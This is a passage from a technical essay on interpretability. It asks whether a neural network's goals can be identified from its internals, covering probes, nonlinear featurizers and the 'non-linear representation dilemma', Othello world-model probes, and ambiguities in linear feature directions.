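Much of the evidence from probes doesn't require a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test that used only averages of fixed word vectors to identify which of 12 emotions a story was about. This method was correct 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, although the writer had been forbidden to name the emotion. Such averages can't explain the steering results, but they show that an accurate emotion probe may be detecting vocabulary.

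### The missing circular goal

None of the studies cited here shows a trained agent that stores its goal on a circle or by magnitude. The emotion ring comes closest in shape, but it arranges average vectors for different emotions, and the experiments don't show a model trying to reach or keep a position on it.

A better test would be to train an agent to follow whatever compass heading it is given, look for a circle that represents the target heading, and change only the angle on that circle. If the agent turned to the new heading and kept to it, this would be good evidence that the network represents its goal on a circle. Researchers would have to rule out that the circle represents the agent's current heading, since changing that could also make it turn. To test for a magnitude code, they could give an agent with a small recurrent memory a list of places to visit in order, which resembles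 the task on which Csordás and colleagues found onion representations.

### Whether there is a goal to read

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside networks. Their main objection is multiple realisability, which means that systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms, and one system may use several. A probe trained on some of these mechanisms may miss the others.

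To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict each network's task from its weights, but neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

This can happen even when the task is easy to recover. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. One task requires ab = 2, and the other requires ab = −2. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both solve the first task, while (1, −2) and (−1, 2) solve the second. Both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0), so no linear function of a and b can separate the solutions to one task from the solutions to the other. But we can identify each network's task by giving it the input 1, because it outputs 2 if it solves the first task and −2 if it solves the second.

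A nonlinear classifier could learn to multiply the weights, but this becomes harder with many weights and only 1,000 examples. This explanation also assumes that the networks had at least one hidden layer. Without one, the weights directly give the boundary between the two classes, so two clearly different tasks should be easy to tell apart. The chance-level result would then need another explanation.

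The experiment therefore has limited bearing on the searches described above. Those searches mostly used activations, which show what a network does with a particular input, and usually covered one network at a time. The classification networks also had no environment to act in, so their task was a "goal" only in a loose sense.

Some evidence suggests that activations are easier to compare across networks than raw weights. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* describes a linear map between two Gemma 2 models, fitted on some emotions. When applied to an emotion left out of the fitting, the map usually placed it closest to the same emotion in the other model. These models belong to the same family, and emotions are not goals, but the result shows that networks with different weights can sometimes be described in the same terms.

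Some evidence still supports the general objection. Mini and colleagues could not account for all the ways the cheese's location affected their agent. The Craftax agent changed its behaviour when researchers transplanted weights but not when they added probe vectors. Rajcic and Søgaard also point to research on mice whose brains track their progress through a task. An agent that tracks its progress in this way might reliably reach its goal without representing the goal itself.

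They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the network. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow, and we may say it is looking for cheese because the yellow things in its maze are cheese. We could learn from its activations everything about how it represents yellow, whether as a direction or as a point on a colour surface, but we would have to look at the maze to know that it was finding cheese.

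## Whether allowing curved features leaves a network's goal undetermined

Most of the searches described above were for single directions, so they could have missed a goal that depends on a curve or a magnitude code. Letting a goal refer to any feature, linear or not, would fix this, but it would also make descriptions of goals easier to fit. With no restrictions on the features, a good fit would be little evidence that the network has the goal described.

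Describing the weekday circle requires little extra freedom, because a rotation can isolate the circle's plane and only the score has to be nonlinear. An onion representation requires more, because the analyst needs a nonlinear function even to separate the features.

### Testing an algorithm with a featurizer

Researchers can use a featurizer, like the one for onions, to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They replace one of the featurizer's variables with its value from another run, translate the result back into an activation, and let the network finish running. If the algorithm describes the network, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The algorithm's score is the share of tests in which the two outputs match.

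Feucht and colleagues used this kind of test on calendar questions, with a rotation as the featurizer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the featurizer can be any invertible function.

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network has to say whether two inputs a and b, each +1 or −1, are the same. By some layer it has already computed the answer, p = ab, and it still carries an unused copy of the first input, q = a. Later layers output "same" if p is positive and "different" if it is negative. An analyst wrongly believes that this layer stores a and b and that later layers compare them. The analyst chooses the featurizer

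u = q, v = pq, with the inverse p = uv, q = u

On real inputs, u equals a and v equals b. In the run with a = b = 1, (p, q) is (1, 1). Replacing u with −1 from another run and translating back gives (−1, −1), and the network answers "different", as the analyst predicted. The test succeeds for all 16 pairs of runs even though the network compares nothing after this layer, because the multiplication in the featurizer does the comparison. A rotation can't multiply, and the best one gives the predicted answer for only 10 of the 16 pairs.

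### Any algorithm with the right outputs

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable featurizer exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
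- The network solves the task, so its outputs already match the algorithm's.

They also showed that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds the featurizer layer by layer. Since every input has its own activation, the featurizer can work like a lookup table, storing the value the algorithm would compute in one variable and the remaining information in the others. After a replacement, the variables may form a combination that no input produces. The featurizer then maps that combination to an activation from which the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm would give for it. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

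The theorem only proves that such a featurizer exists, so the researchers also tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space but always have an inverse. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. The researchers tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the algorithm fitted all four perfectly when their weights were still random. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover these results.

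Another experiment used two algorithms that always give the same answer. In terms of the earlier scheduling example, an assistant should accept a meeting if the day is free and either the boss or a client asks for it. One algorithm checks whether the day is free and whether either of them has asked. The other checks for "free and the boss asks" and for "free and a client asks", then accepts if either is true. The researchers trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, and could tell them apart using rotations. From the second layer on, each network's own algorithm scored almost perfectly, while the other algorithm scored only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With the nonlinear featurizer, the two algorithms' scores were almost the same.

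### What this means for a goal

A claim about a network's goal is often a claim that the network runs a particular algorithm, which computes how well each option serves the goal and then picks the best one. If two goals lead to the same action on every possible input, an unrestricted featurizer can make the network appear to pursue either. For example, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would always lead to the same action if the cheese were always in the corner.

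The theorem doesn't allow an analyst to attribute just any goal to the network, because the goal still has to match the network's behaviour. In a maze where the cheese has been moved, the agent's route is evidence about which goal it has. But the theorem gives reason to doubt that an analyst can identify the goal by looking inside the network before seeing it in such a maze. This is a serious limitation, because one reason to look inside a network is to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

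Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy, arguing that if any mapping between physical and computational states counts, almost anything implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this argument with the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept even a contrived featurizer as evidence of implementation, because it gives real control over the network's outputs, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, and a contrived featurizer may be useless for that.

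A perfect fit can also be undesirable. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call a representation mistaken only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description of the system. Suppose a mouse runs to cheese and occasionally to a yellow tile. The description "it seeks cheese and some yellow tiles" fits every run, but it implies that the mouse never makes a mistake. We have to accept a description that fits slightly worse to say that the mouse wants cheese and was fooled by the tile.

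### Directions are not unique either

Allowing only linear featurizers blocks the theorem, but it doesn't leave a single vocabulary for describing goals. For one thing, the gap between a feature's writing and reading directions can be far larger than it was for "cat" and "happy". Suppose c₁, c₂, and so on are perpendicular vectors of length one, and that a* and b* are two more. Let feature i have the writing vector aᵢ and the reading vector bᵢ:

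aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*, bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*

Then b₁ · a₁ = 1 and b₁ · a₂ = 0, so every feature can be read back exactly. The cosine similarity of a₁ and b₁ is only 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees), while that of the writing vectors a₁ and a₂ is 0.9. Garg and colleagues used this construction to prove that a feature's reading and writing vectors can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular, even when there are far more features than dimensions.

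This matters to anyone who finds a goal-related feature with a probe and then steers along the probe. In the example, adding b₁ to the activation raises feature 1 by 10 but also raises every other feature by 9, while adding a₁ raises feature 1 by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. A sparse autoencoder also has separate weights for reading and writing each entry, and Garg and colleagues suggest there is no need to decide which set of weights is the "true" feature.

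The oddity depends on long vectors, which in the example have a length of 3.16. If no vector may be longer than γ and the features read back exactly, the similarity between a feature's two vectors is at least 1/γ². At γ = 1 the two coincide, and different features have perpendicular vectors. With small reading errors, these results hold approximately. A network's vectors can exceed such a limit, but there is some reason to expect them not to, because a reading vector of length 3.16 also makes noise 3.16 times larger. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes a similar limit in its definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

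The weights in a linear goal description can be ambiguous too. For example, the three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have reading vectors that add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three weights never changes the score. The weights (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) therefore describe the same function of the activation. One analyst could report that the network's goal rewards only the first feature, and another that it penalises only the other two. This kind of ambiguity arises whenever there are more features than dimensions.

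*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the coordinates inside a block of directions are defined only up to rotation, so a plane has no privileged axes. If the weights on the weekday plane are (1, 0), turning the axes by 45 degrees changes them to (0.71, −0.71), but the favourite day stays the same. An analyst can avoid this problem by reporting the favourite day instead of the weights. It is harder to avoid choosing between kinds of description, as with the largest recurrent networks, which pass both the linear test and the onion test.

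### Othello, described twice

A feature can also look nonlinear only because researchers have described it badly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip the discs they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves, and the network learned to continue them with legal moves, making an illegal one 0.01% of the time.

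Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but small nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 25% of the time, so they weren't just computing the board themselves. The researchers also edited activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network's moves were then mostly legal on the new board. They concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

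Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network for the test mentioned earlier, in which linear probes could almost always tell the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("theirs"). The two descriptions differ by a multiplication. Write owner = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and turn = +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

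colour = owner × turn

Both sets of results were correct, because a linear probe can read the owner but only a nonlinear probe can also multiply it by the turn.

Interventions worked about equally well under either description. Without an edit, the network's moves averaged 2.72 errors against the altered board. Editing with the nonlinear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding a "mine" or "theirs" vector reduced it to 0.10. The case for "mine" and "theirs" rests more on the simplicity of the map and on what the rest of the network does. For example, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that look only at the current player's moves and others that look only at the opponent's. The description also suits the task, because the network has to predict moves for both sides in turn, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out.

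This network was trained to play legal moves, not to win. But suppose a similar network tried to keep as many discs as possible. One positive weight on "mine" for each square would be enough to express its goal. Fixed weights on colour could not express it, because the goal would favour black discs on some moves and white discs on others. An analyst who finds a nonlinear goal should therefore look for better properties to describe it with before trying a more powerful featurizer.

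Relabelling is also risky, because a label can hide as much complexity as a map. An analyst who could invent any label would be as unconstrained as one who could use any featurizer. The property "Black on Black's turn and white on White's turn" is reasonable only because it has a simple meaning in the game.

### Limits on the featurizer

The simplest way to rule out lookup tables is to limit the featurizer's complexity. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress, whereas the most powerful featurizers fitted well throughout training. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear maps here, but they could not justify this intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Researchers never settled a similar debate about how complex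 a probe may be.

Linearity is also a crude measure of simplicity. The onion edit is nonlinear in how it treats position, but for a GRU with 64 channels it has 2,176 adjustable numbers (30 symbol vectors of 64 numbers each, plus four scale parameters per channel), about as many as the 2,016 in a rotation of the same space. It is far less flexible than a large reversible network. For pretrained language models, a linear featurizer is still a sensible default, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that such a model stores nonlinearly and uses in its computation.

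Testing on new inputs catches featurizers that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the nonlinear featurizer no longer worked on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The new inputs have to differ from the training examples in a relevant way, though. The random network had passed the test on new sentences with familiar names, and in the experiment with two rival algorithms, the networks passed for both algorithms on new inputs. For a goal, the most useful new inputs are situations in which the rival goals would lead to different actions. If nobody can think of one, this test can't show which goal the network has.

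An analyst could also require edited activations to stay close to ones that the network normally produces. The theorem already takes each replacement value from a real run, but the edited activation as a whole can still be far from any normal one. This rule would exclude featurizers that depend on such activations. It would not have exposed the false description in the example with p and q, because all four activations there come from real inputs. It could also exclude informative experiments. Some of the boards that Li and colleagues created can't arise in legal play, yet the network still responded to them sensibly.

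Checking which parts of an activation the later weights respond to would rule out the featurizer in the example. Changing q alone has no effect on the output, so later layers can't be using it as the first input. The edit to u worked only because it also changed p. Linear features make this check easier because a neuron in the next layer can read one in a single step. But requiring every feature to be readable in one step would exclude onion representations, which a GRU can read over many steps. Even if later layers use a variable, it may be only an input to the goal, like the location of the cheese in the maze agent.

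None of these limits is enough alone, but together they can make a claim about a nonlinear goal testable. Suppose an analyst claims that a small recurrent network has the goal of making the third item in its memory "d". They could choose the form of the onion featurizer in advance, fit it to some lists and test it on others. They could also try the same featurizer on an untrained network, and with a rival goal, such as making the last item "d". The two goals are the same for lists of three items, so the analyst would also need longer lists, such as one with "d" third and another symbol last.
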